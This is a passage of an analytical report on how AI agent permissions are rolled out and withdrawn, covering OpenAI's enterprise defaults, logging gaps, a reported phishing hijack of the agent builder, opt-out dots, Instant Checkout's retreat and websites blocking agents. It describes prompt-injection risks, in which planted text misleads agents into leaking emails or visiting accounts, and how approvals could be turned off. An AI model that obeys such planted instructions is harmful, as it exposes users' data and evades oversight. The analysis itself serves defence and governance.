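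OpenAI released Atlas 19 days after Comet became free. OpenAI must have started building Atlas earlier, but the free release of Comet may have influenced when Atlas launched and how many people could use its agent. OpenAI published no attack success rate for Atlas at launch, so competition explains the timing better than any published safety evidence.

The summer of 2026 is harder to interpret. Google let Spark use signed-in accounts on 30 July, Anthropic made its extension generally available in August, and OpenAI added sign-in to its cloud browser on 25 August. The companies may have been responding to each other. But their models had also become much harder to deceive over the previous year, which could have led all three to expand independently at about the same time.

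Other decisions are hard to explain by competition. Anthropic waited ten months after Comet became free before making its extension generally available. Google, which says billions of people rely on Chrome, still offered auto browse to only some of its subscribers in December 2026. OpenAI launched Operator before any of these three rival products existed. In September 2026 it shelved a model that had done badly in safety tests, even though rivals were releasing their own models.

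Cost could explain some of the delays too. Google limits AI Pro subscribers to 20 auto browse tasks a day, and OpenAI said greater efficiency let it open dots to Plus subscribers. A company whose agent is expensive to run has a reason to start with its highest-paying customers, even if it has no safety concerns.

None of the four companies is known to have said that it widened a permission because a rival had. Anthropic came close in August 2025, when it wrote that other browser agents were "already emerging, making this work especially urgent". "This work" meant making browser agents safe, but the same reasoning could equally justify releasing Anthropic's own agent sooner.

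Rivals can also improve each other's safeguards. After the Comet disclosure, Brave recommended that browsers check an agent's actions against the user's request and keep agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing. Google's critic checks actions this way, and Atlas had a separate agent mode. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, one of the Brave researchers writes that OpenAI adopted several of the recommendations in Atlas.

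This kind of competition would be stronger if customers could tell which agent was safer. They can easily see whether an agent pays for their shopping or leaves payment to them, but they can't compare how well agents resist attacks, because Google and Perplexity publish no attack rates for their products, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish rates from different tests.

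## What organisations' administrators can switch off

Companies and universities can't compare the agents' attack rates either, but they can decide whether all their staff may use the agents. Each organisation has a shared ChatGPT account, which OpenAI calls a workspace, where an administrator can switch features on and off. OpenAI sets each feature's default, and the administrator can keep or change it. Both choices offer some evidence of how much risk OpenAI and the administrators see in the agents.

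The main plans are Business, for smaller companies, Enterprise, for large ones, and Edu, for universities and schools.

### Which features start switched off

The table shows the starting settings for Enterprise workspaces. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026).

| As of | Product or permission | Starting setting | What an administrator can limit |
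|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Off | Access to agent mode; from September, blocked sites on request |
| October 2025 | Developer mode | None stated | Who can build, test and use each connector |
| December 2025 | Apps and connectors | Off | Access by role; single actions |
| March 2026 | Write actions in Google and Microsoft apps | Off | Each action in each app |
| April 2026 | Workspace agents | Off | Who can use, build and publish them |
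| June 2026 | Atlas | Off | Sign-in to Atlas; agent mode |
| July 2026 | ChatGPT Work | Off for two weeks, then on | Access by role; local and cloud tasks separately |
| August 2026 | Tasks that start from an event in an app | Off | Whether members can create them |
| November 2026 | Dots | Off for two weeks, then on | Access by role; single dots |

Until the spring of 2026, large organisations got a new OpenAI agent only if an administrator switched it on. With ChatGPT Work in July, OpenAI began switching agents on automatically after a short preview unless the administrator objected. It had already done this with less risky features, such as shared projects in September 2025.

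OpenAI may leave a feature off by default even when it doesn't consider the feature dangerous. In March 2026, it also left GPT-5.3 Instant off in Enterprise workspaces, although this was an ordinary chat model it described as more accurate than the previous one. Large customers often want to review any change before their staff see it.

Atlas is a clearer example. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* told both Business and Enterprise customers not to use the browser with regulated, confidential or production data. Yet Atlas was off by default for Enterprise and on by default for Business, where no administrator had to approve it. Connectors had the same defaults in November 2025. The browser was no safer in a small company, so the difference probably reflects what large customers demand more than how OpenAI judged the risk.

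### Limits on people, websites and actions

Since July 2025, Enterprise and Edu administrators have been able to use roles to give groups of people different permissions. A university could, for example, allow an agent for its staff but not its students. According to OpenAI, Business administrators can only enable or disable an app for the whole workspace.

OpenAI lets some workspaces apply Lockdown Mode through a role, so an administrator can turn it on for the people who handle sensitive data.

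In September 2025, a workspace owner had to ask OpenAI to keep ChatGPT agent off a website. A year later, OpenAI let Enterprise administrators set their own rules for its desktop software. They can allow or block websites, restrict uploads and downloads, and decide how long a user's approval of a site lasts.

Digital Matters points out a gap in these rules. Users can't override them in the Chrome extension, but they don't apply when ChatGPT operates the browser through Computer Use, a feature that controls programs on the user's computer. An administrator who has blocked the payroll website therefore has to restrict Computer Use as well. They should be able to do this with OpenAI's rules for desktop programs, which can block specific apps.

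Administrators can also switch off individual actions in a connected app. Since November 2025, they have been able to let a custom connector read data but not change it. A new action stays off until an administrator approves it, but an existing action keeps its setting when the developer changes it, so an action that was harmless when approved could become riskier and stay on.

A separate setting determines when ChatGPT asks employees for approval. In June 2026, OpenAI offered administrators three main choices: "Always ask", "Any changes" and "Important actions". Under "Important actions", the default, ChatGPT reads from connected apps without asking and pauses only before actions that might have a meaningful effect outside ChatGPT, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo.

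This default saves employees many interruptions, but it lets ChatGPT read both private messages and text from strangers without asking. Those are two of the three elements of Willison's trifecta. An administrator worried about data theft can choose "Always ask" for the mailbox and keep the default for a calendar.

### Logs and the flaw in the agent builder

Atlas sent no logs to OpenAI's compliance system, from which Enterprise customers export records for audits and security monitoring. Administrators can't watch every employee's agent, so they rely on logs to find out what went wrong. If a planted instruction had misled an employee's Atlas agent, the company's security team would have had no OpenAI log of what the agent did.

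OpenAI also used a single switch for agent mode in Atlas and ChatGPT, so a company that allowed Atlas couldn't block the agent there while letting staff use it in OpenAI's remote browser.

The records are much better for workspace agents. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) lists the logged events, which include changes to an agent, the start and end of each run, the agent's messages and its requests to connected apps. OpenAI designed the system so that 99% of events appear within 30 minutes. That is quick enough for an investigation, but an agent can send many emails in that time.

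On 24 July 2026, Fadilpašić reported that attackers could start with a single phishing link, hijack the tool for building workspace agents, and use it to create malicious agents. Fadilpašić wrote that the link "could have spelled disaster", which suggests the attack no longer worked by then.

An administrator who checked the logs could have seen a new agent, its configuration and the apps it had called. But if the attacker had used an employee's account, the logs might have shown that employee as the builder. The agent could have looked legitimate until someone asked the employee about it. The administrator could then have deleted it.

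Approvals might not have stopped such an agent. By default, workspace agents must ask a person to approve write actions, but OpenAI lets the builder change this, so someone who controlled the builder might have been able to turn that requirement off.

Administrators could have reduced the risk by letting only a few people build agents. They can also restrict agents that use a shared connection, such as one login to the company's file store. That restriction matters most in Slack, where an agent generally uses either a shared connection or the builder's own, because Slack can't interrupt a request to check the access of the person making it.

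Workspace agents were off by default in Enterprise workspaces, which also helped. Unless someone had switched them on, employees had no agent builder for an attacker to hijack, even through a flaw that nobody had found yet.

### How dots went from opting in to opting out

At first, Enterprise employees could have a dot only if an administrator switched on the beta. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI started a two-week preview for Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces. Releasebot's *ChatGPT Enterprise/EDU Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's announcement that dots would become available by default on 18 November. Administrators who didn't want them had to opt out.

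The change matters most in workspaces where administrators leave the setting alone. Suppose there are 100 workspaces with 1,000 members each. In 20 of them the administrators want dots, in another 20 they don't, and in the other 60 they never look at the setting.

- If administrators have to opt in, 20,000 people can create a dot.
- If they have to opt out, 80,000 people can.

If one person in ten creates a dot, the number of dots rises from 2,000 to 8,000, even though nobody in the 60 additional organisations has decided that the benefits are worth the risk. An attacker who sends the same email to everyone then reaches four times as many dots.

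These numbers are invented, and several things could make the real increase smaller. Switching dots on doesn't create any, because each member has to set up their own (Digital Matters, *ChatGPT Dots Turn On by Default November 18 for Enterprise and Edu*, 2026). What a dot can access also depends on the workspace's apps, which were off by default when OpenAI opened its app directory in December 2025. If they are still off, a dot can't read the company's mailbox through an app, though it might still reach it through its browser.

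The risk is therefore greatest in a workspace whose administrator switched on Gmail for ordinary chats and later overlooked the notice about dots. That administrator accepted that ChatGPT would read emails when an employee asked, but a dot can read them while the employee is asleep.

OpenAI gives people access to a feature if any of their roles allows it, even if another role forbids it. Suppose an accountant has a "Finance" role with dots switched off and an "All staff" role that follows the workspace's default. When that default changes on 18 November, the accountant gets a dot through the "All staff" role, even though the "Finance" role still has dots switched off. OpenAI told administrators to check permissions before and after the change.

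OpenAI had also planned to start charging for dots on 18 November. Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Dots Billing Moves to January 14, 2027 for Enterprise* (2026) reports that the company postponed this by eight weeks. The delay saves customers money, but a bill might have alerted administrators who hadn't noticed that dots were on.

OpenAI gives no safety reason for the new default in its announcement, but it lists controls that make dots easier to manage. Administrators can see members' dots and their connections, pause the dots and review their use, and workspace owners can delete them. OpenAI could also argue that employees who can't have a dot at work may give company documents to a personal one, which the administrator can't see.

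These are reasons to offer dots to organisations, but they don't justify treating an administrator's silence as agreement. OpenAI could have provided the same controls and left dots off until each administrator agreed. By switching dots on automatically, it gets more users and, from January, probably more revenue.

### What buyers' choices reveal

Administrators' choices would be useful evidence, because administrators know what data their organisation holds and may have to answer for a leak. But OpenAI's release notes don't give the number of workspaces that changed a starting setting. Such a count would also be harder to interpret now. When administrators had to opt in, an agent was switched on only if the administrator wanted it, whereas dots may be on because the administrator approved them or because the administrator never saw the notice.

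*RBAC Settings Recommendations for Edu* (2025), a guide for university administrators from OpenAI's training programme, recommended switching connectors on because read-only access didn't appear to carry "any significant risk". It also suggested giving students, staff and faculty access to deep research.

This was poor advice, because OpenAI had warned in July that an agent could leak what it read through a connector. The guide's settings also allowed deep research on a mailbox, the combination used in the staged attack that worked half the time. The guide did tell universities to limit access in the connected services themselves, which would keep some data out of the agent's reach.

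The guide was also out of date. According to the guide, a university had to enable a connector for everyone or no one, but OpenAI had introduced limits by role in August. An administrator who relied on it might have given thousands of students a connector that only a few researchers needed.

Other advice was more cautious. OpenAI recommended trying Atlas with a small group, test data and no production passwords. It told customers who needed audit logs or the usual security certifications to treat Atlas as "out of scope for now". For the Chrome extension, Digital Matters advised nonprofits without Enterprise controls to block it from their donor database, payment processor and payroll using Chrome's own settings.

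### What a Plus subscriber can control

Plus subscribers have many of the same kinds of control as administrators, such as pausing a dot, refusing a website or turning on Lockdown Mode, but they have to set them themselves. They don't get the compliance logs that would let a security team search for the same attack across hundreds of accounts.

An Enterprise employee is subject to an administrator's limits as well as these personal choices. If the administrator has blocked a website, the employee can't unblock it, even if a planted message persuades them to try. A Plus subscriber can lift every limit they have set, and might do so if the dot gives a convincing reason.

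The subscriber knows more about the task than an administrator does. An administrator can decide whether the sales team's agents may send emails, but the organisation still depends on the employee to read the confirmation and notice if a particular email is a mistake.

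## Whether a permission can be withdrawn: Instant Checkout, merchants and developers

An administrator can switch an agent off for one organisation, but only OpenAI can withdraw a permission from everyone. Gradual release relies on OpenAI doing this when necessary. If OpenAI loosens a limit partly to learn what happens, it has to be able to tighten it again if the results are bad.

### Why taking a permission back may get harder

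Suppose OpenAI lets dots order household goods without asking. Shops adjust their fraud filters to accept the orders, developers write apps that depend on them, and users set up a monthly delivery of cat food and stop thinking about it. If OpenAI then requires approval for each order again, a user who misses a request doesn't get the cat food. Shops, developers and users will complain about what they have lost. Users whom the change saves from a wrong purchase have no reason to defend it, because they don't know that it saved them.

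The worry is that this pressure only favours wider permissions. Suppose that withdrawing a permission costs each business that uses it $5,000 in repairs. With 12 businesses, the total is $60,000, which OpenAI might accept to remove a serious flaw. With 10,000, it is $50 million. The harm from the flaw would usually grow with use too, so withdrawal could still be worthwhile. But the businesses can send OpenAI their repair bills, while much of the harm may go unnoticed.

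How much breaks also depends on what OpenAI takes back. Restoring the pause for a user's approval is technically easy in connected apps, because ChatGPT's own software holds the call until the user decides, and the developer's server only has to wait. Removing a kind of action is harder on developers, since an app built to close repair tickets is useless if ChatGPT can no longer close them. Taking an agent away from a whole group of subscribers breaks everything they have set up with it.

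### What OpenAI closed in March 2026

OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout, the "Buy" button inside a chat, from most shops within six months of launch, which makes it a good test of whether a permission can be withdrawn.

Accounts differ on how final the withdrawal was. *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*, by the research firm Forrester, dates the removal to 4 March 2026 and qualifies it with "at least for now". Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* calls it a pause, while Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI "retired" the feature. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery*, OpenAI's documentation still offered Instant Checkout to approved partners after the change.

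On 24 March 2026, OpenAI said in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* that it was letting merchants use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping users choose products. For most shops, ChatGPT would recommend a product and send the buyer to the shop to pay. Shopify merchants could take payment on their own websites, which opened in a browser inside the ChatGPT app.

OpenAI kept the Agentic Commerce Protocol and extended it so that merchants could use it to supply product data and promotions. It said that retailers including Target, Best Buy and Wayfair had already connected to the protocol for that purpose. Users could also still make some purchases inside ChatGPT, through apps that retailers built themselves. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in mid-March only the grocery delivery company Instacart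 offered direct checkout in such an app. Walmart then launched an app that supported its own payment system and loyalty scheme.

OpenAI withdrew its general "Buy" button but kept most of the system behind it. Merchants who had prepared product feeds could still use them, so they lost less from the withdrawal. Merchants who wanted customers to keep paying inside ChatGPT now had to develop an app.

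### Why Instant Checkout failed

OpenAI said the first version had lacked the "flexibility" it wanted to give merchants. Fortune blames errors in the process and OpenAI's fee, which it says put merchants off. EcomCrew's *OpenAI Pulls Back on ChatGPT Instant Checkout* adds that OpenAI never built a system to collect and pay state sales taxes. These explanations are compatible, since a shop has little reason to pay a fee for a checkout that makes mistakes and leaves it with extra work.

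Few merchants joined Instant Checkout. Retail Systems reports that Shopify's president said on 3 March that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, including ChatGPT. Even if all of them used Instant Checkout, that was a dozen of the million merchants OpenAI had promised. The count leaves out Etsy and Walmart, which offered many more products, but OpenAI could settle the withdrawal directly with each company.

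Walmart's pilot provides the best figures on customers. From November 2025, the company offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout, according to Search Engine Land's *Walmart*. Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive, said shoppers were a third as likely to buy inside ChatGPT as when they clicked through to Walmart's website.

Both groups started in ChatGPT, so the gap can't be explained simply by visitors to Walmart's website being more determined to buy. But PPC Land's *Walmart's ChatGPT checkout flopped* describes a comparison between products sold in the chat and products that required a click to the website. If these were different kinds of product, that could explain part of the gap. Still, Walmart had expected enough from the feature to list 200,000 products, so it had no obvious reason to make the results look bad.

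Other evidence supports this. Shopifreaks, an e-commerce newsletter, reports that fewer than 1% of shoppers bought through the "Buy" button, compared with an industry average of 3% to 4%. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* describes a March 2026 survey in which regular users of AI tools that answer questions said they used them least for completing purchases.

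Instant Checkout shows that OpenAI can withdraw a purchasing permission quickly, even after promoting it as the first step towards a new kind of commerce. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI could withdraw a permission people depend on, because hardly anyone depended on this one. Retailers such as Walmart even added to the pressure to withdraw it, since they preferred to handle checkout themselves. OpenAI also gave a commercial reason for the withdrawal, not a safety one. The hard case would be a permission that millions of people use and like but that OpenAI finds to be unsafe.

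The withdrawal didn't last long either. Just over eight months after the date Forrester gives, OpenAI launched Wallet, which lets dots pay at shops that have never adopted the protocol. OpenAI also dropped the fee, at least for now. These changes removed two of the obstacles that had kept merchants away from Instant Checkout.

Wallet may be easier to withdraw from merchants, because those that never built anything for it would only notice that some orders had stopped. Withdrawing it from users could be harder, especially once they can delegate purchases and rely on a dot to make them.

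### Shops and banks that refuse agents

Websites as well as OpenAI can limit what OpenAI's agents may do, because a website can refuse to deal with them. Several large companies refused them in the autumn of 2026. *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents* (Neely, 2026) summarises a report by The Verge on some of these decisions, and *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats* (Smalley, 2026) describes United's.

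| Company | What it refuses | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Purchases by agents | In its case against Perplexity: broken terms, a worse shopping experience and privacy risks |
| United Airlines | Agents that buy flights or manage reservations | Leaked logins, unintended purchases and possible breaches of federal rules |
| JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab | Access to customers' accounts | Security |
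| Delta | Ticket bookings by agents | None known |
| Yelp | Agents that don't pay for its data licence | None known beyond the payment |

United announced its block two days before OpenAI launched Wallet. One of its reasons was that a human has to confirm at check-in that the bags contain no banned substances, such as explosives. An AI company would find it hard to resolve this objection with better security, because an agent that ticks the box hasn't checked the bags.

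A website's block can stop an attack even when planted text has completely misled the agent. If a false hotel review sends a dot to the user's Schwab account, Schwab can refuse the visit without determining whether the dot has been misled. But the block protects only Schwab's site, and the dot can still leak the user's emails elsewhere.

Companies also block agents for reasons that have little to do with customers' safety. Amazon has advertising revenue to protect, since an agent doesn't look at adverts as a shopper does. Neely points out that Yelp's rule offers agents access if they pay, and suggests that blocking may be a negotiating position. If so, a company may lift its block when it gets a good offer, whether or not agents have become safer.

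Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026, according to Forrester. Even so, Constantin reports that Amazon still stopped agents from buying on its site in November.

Raj Ananthanpillai, who runs the identity verification company Trua, told Smalley that blocking "just delays the inevitable" and argued for verified identity tokens instead. His company would benefit from their wider use. A token could prove whose agent has arrived, which would help with shared passwords, but it would not show whether someone had deceived the agent before it got there.

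### Amazon's case against Perplexity

A website's owner has to recognise agents before refusing them. The owner can list unwanted programs in a file called robots.txt, but this is only a request. Amazon listed two OpenAI programs that collect information from websites, and EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that the programs could legally ignore the file.

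Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not welcome in the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to add a label to its agent's requests that would have let Amazon identify and block the agent (Ropes & Gray, *Tool or Intruder*, 2026).

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. Perplexity's Comet had entered password-protected Amazon accounts with the account holders' agreement but against Amazon's wishes. On 9 March 2026, a district court found that the customers' agreement was not enough and ordered Perplexity to stop, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

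On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that order. According to Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, the court reasoned that the user accesses Amazon with the help of Perplexity's tool, so Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity itself accesses it. The institute had filed a brief urging the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the law. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls this the first federal appeals ruling on how the law applies to such agents.

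The decision makes it harder for a shop to keep agents out by going to court. However, the judges limited it to the facts of the case and set no general rule about AI agents, according to Retail Insight Network, and they sent the case back for further proceedings. Overturning the order also doesn't require Amazon to let Comet in. A shop can still use a firewall to block agents if it can tell them from people.

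The reasoning fits some agents better than others. Comet's assistant worked in the user's own browser and needed the user's direction, while a dot runs on a remote computer and may start work that nobody has just requested. A court could therefore find it less natural to treat each of a dot's visits as the user's own.

### How OpenAI gets its agents admitted

OpenAI took a different approach from Perplexity with the cloud browser, which dots also use. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains how a website can recognise it:

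1. The cloud browser signs each request with a secret key that only OpenAI holds.
2. The website, or the company that runs its firewall, fetches a matching public key from OpenAI.
3. It uses the public key to check that the request really came from ChatGPT.
4. It then lets the request through or blocks it, as the website's owner has chosen.

This gives shops a more reliable way to stop the agent than robots.txt, since an impostor can't forge the signature. OpenAI naturally hopes they won't use it, and encourages partner sites to admit the browser at sign-in and checkout, where a deceived agent can do the most damage. Its work with fraud-prevention companies has the same aim. Pogorelec observes that merchants will have to do most of the adjusting.

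A website's old access rules can carry over to agents with wider permissions. The hosting company Vercel recognises the cloud browser through its existing entry for ChatGPT agent, and the security company Cloudflare still lists an identifier for it under "ChatGPT Operator". Suppose a shop set its firewall in 2025 to admit ChatGPT agent, whose users had to type in their card numbers. The same rule may now admit a dot that pays through Wallet, although the owner never considered that. OpenAI could avoid this by giving agents a new identifier whenever they gain an important permission.

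The signatures also cover only the cloud browser. OpenAI's Chrome extension works in the user's own browser, and a shop may not be able to tell its clicks from the customer's. Atlas had the same problem, because it identified itself to websites as ordinary Chrome. Shops can therefore refuse OpenAI's remote agents more easily than those on a customer's laptop, where an agent may have access to more accounts.

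### Permissions that OpenAI narrowed for safety

OpenAI has tightened some limits after release, but the clearest examples are small. It gave Atlas's agent a separate clipboard, and it promised stricter confirmations after Operator's egg purchase. Neither change removed anything that shops or developers were likely to have built a business on.

The cloud browser was a larger step back because at first it could handle only public pages. OpenAI may have restricted it out of caution, or because the sign-in form wasn't ready. The restriction on signing in lasted less than seven weeks.

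That example suggests OpenAI can most easily narrow a permission when it replaces a product, because users haven't yet built anything on the new one. OpenAI replaced its agents often in 2025 and 2026, so it had several opportunities to do this. It will have fewer if dots become a lasting product with months of memories, schedules and standing instructions.

### Making withdrawal easier

With expiry dates, permissions would end unless users renewed them. Suppose a user lets a dot spend $100 a month on household goods, and the permission lasts three months. If OpenAI finds a flaw that doesn't need an immediate response, it can stop offering renewals, and the permission will disappear over three months without sudden disruption. The drawback is one more request for users to approve without reading, so short expiry periods make the most sense for the riskiest permissions.

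Payment tokens also need to be cancellable. There is little to cancel with Wallet's current tokens, because the network issues one only after the user approves a purchase. A token that lets a dot shop for a month would be more dangerous. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants, describes American Express controls that let cardholders manage the agents they have authorised and review upcoming purchases. Because these controls are in the card company's app, a deceived dot should not be able to change them.

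Card networks could withdraw an agent's access to many shops at once. Mastercard describes a registry of certified agents that shops can check before they accept a request. If a network removed an agent from the registry after a serious attack, every shop that checks it could refuse the agent without changing its own systems. But this would also stop purchases that the user had carefully approved.

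US law may eventually require some of this. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (2026) defines a class of agents that users authorise in a "scope-limited, and revocable manner". Even if it became law, a user's right to revoke an agent's authorisation would not oblige OpenAI to withdraw a permission from everyone.

Developers need to know how much warning they will get before a feature is withdrawn. In mid-February 2026, Digital Commerce 360's *OpenAI expands agentic commerce push* (2026) described a growing list of payment partners, including PayPal, which had agreed to adopt the protocol. Going by Forrester's date, OpenAI removed Instant Checkout 16 days later. Partners may have been told privately, but shops that relied on the news had almost no warning.

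A fixed notice period would be fairer to developers, but it would be dangerous if it also applied to security flaws. OpenAI could promise, say, 90 days' notice of commercial changes while keeping the right to suspend a permission immediately when users are at risk. It could also tell developers in advance what a suspension would involve, such as an app going back to asking before every write action, or to reading only. Developers could then test their apps under those restrictions beforehand.

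Reassuring developers conflicts somewhat with keeping permissions easy to withdraw. Businesses that remember Instant Checkout may put less money into OpenAI's next shopping feature, which would make that feature easier to withdraw. OpenAI wants them to invest more, so it has a commercial reason to promise that permissions will last.
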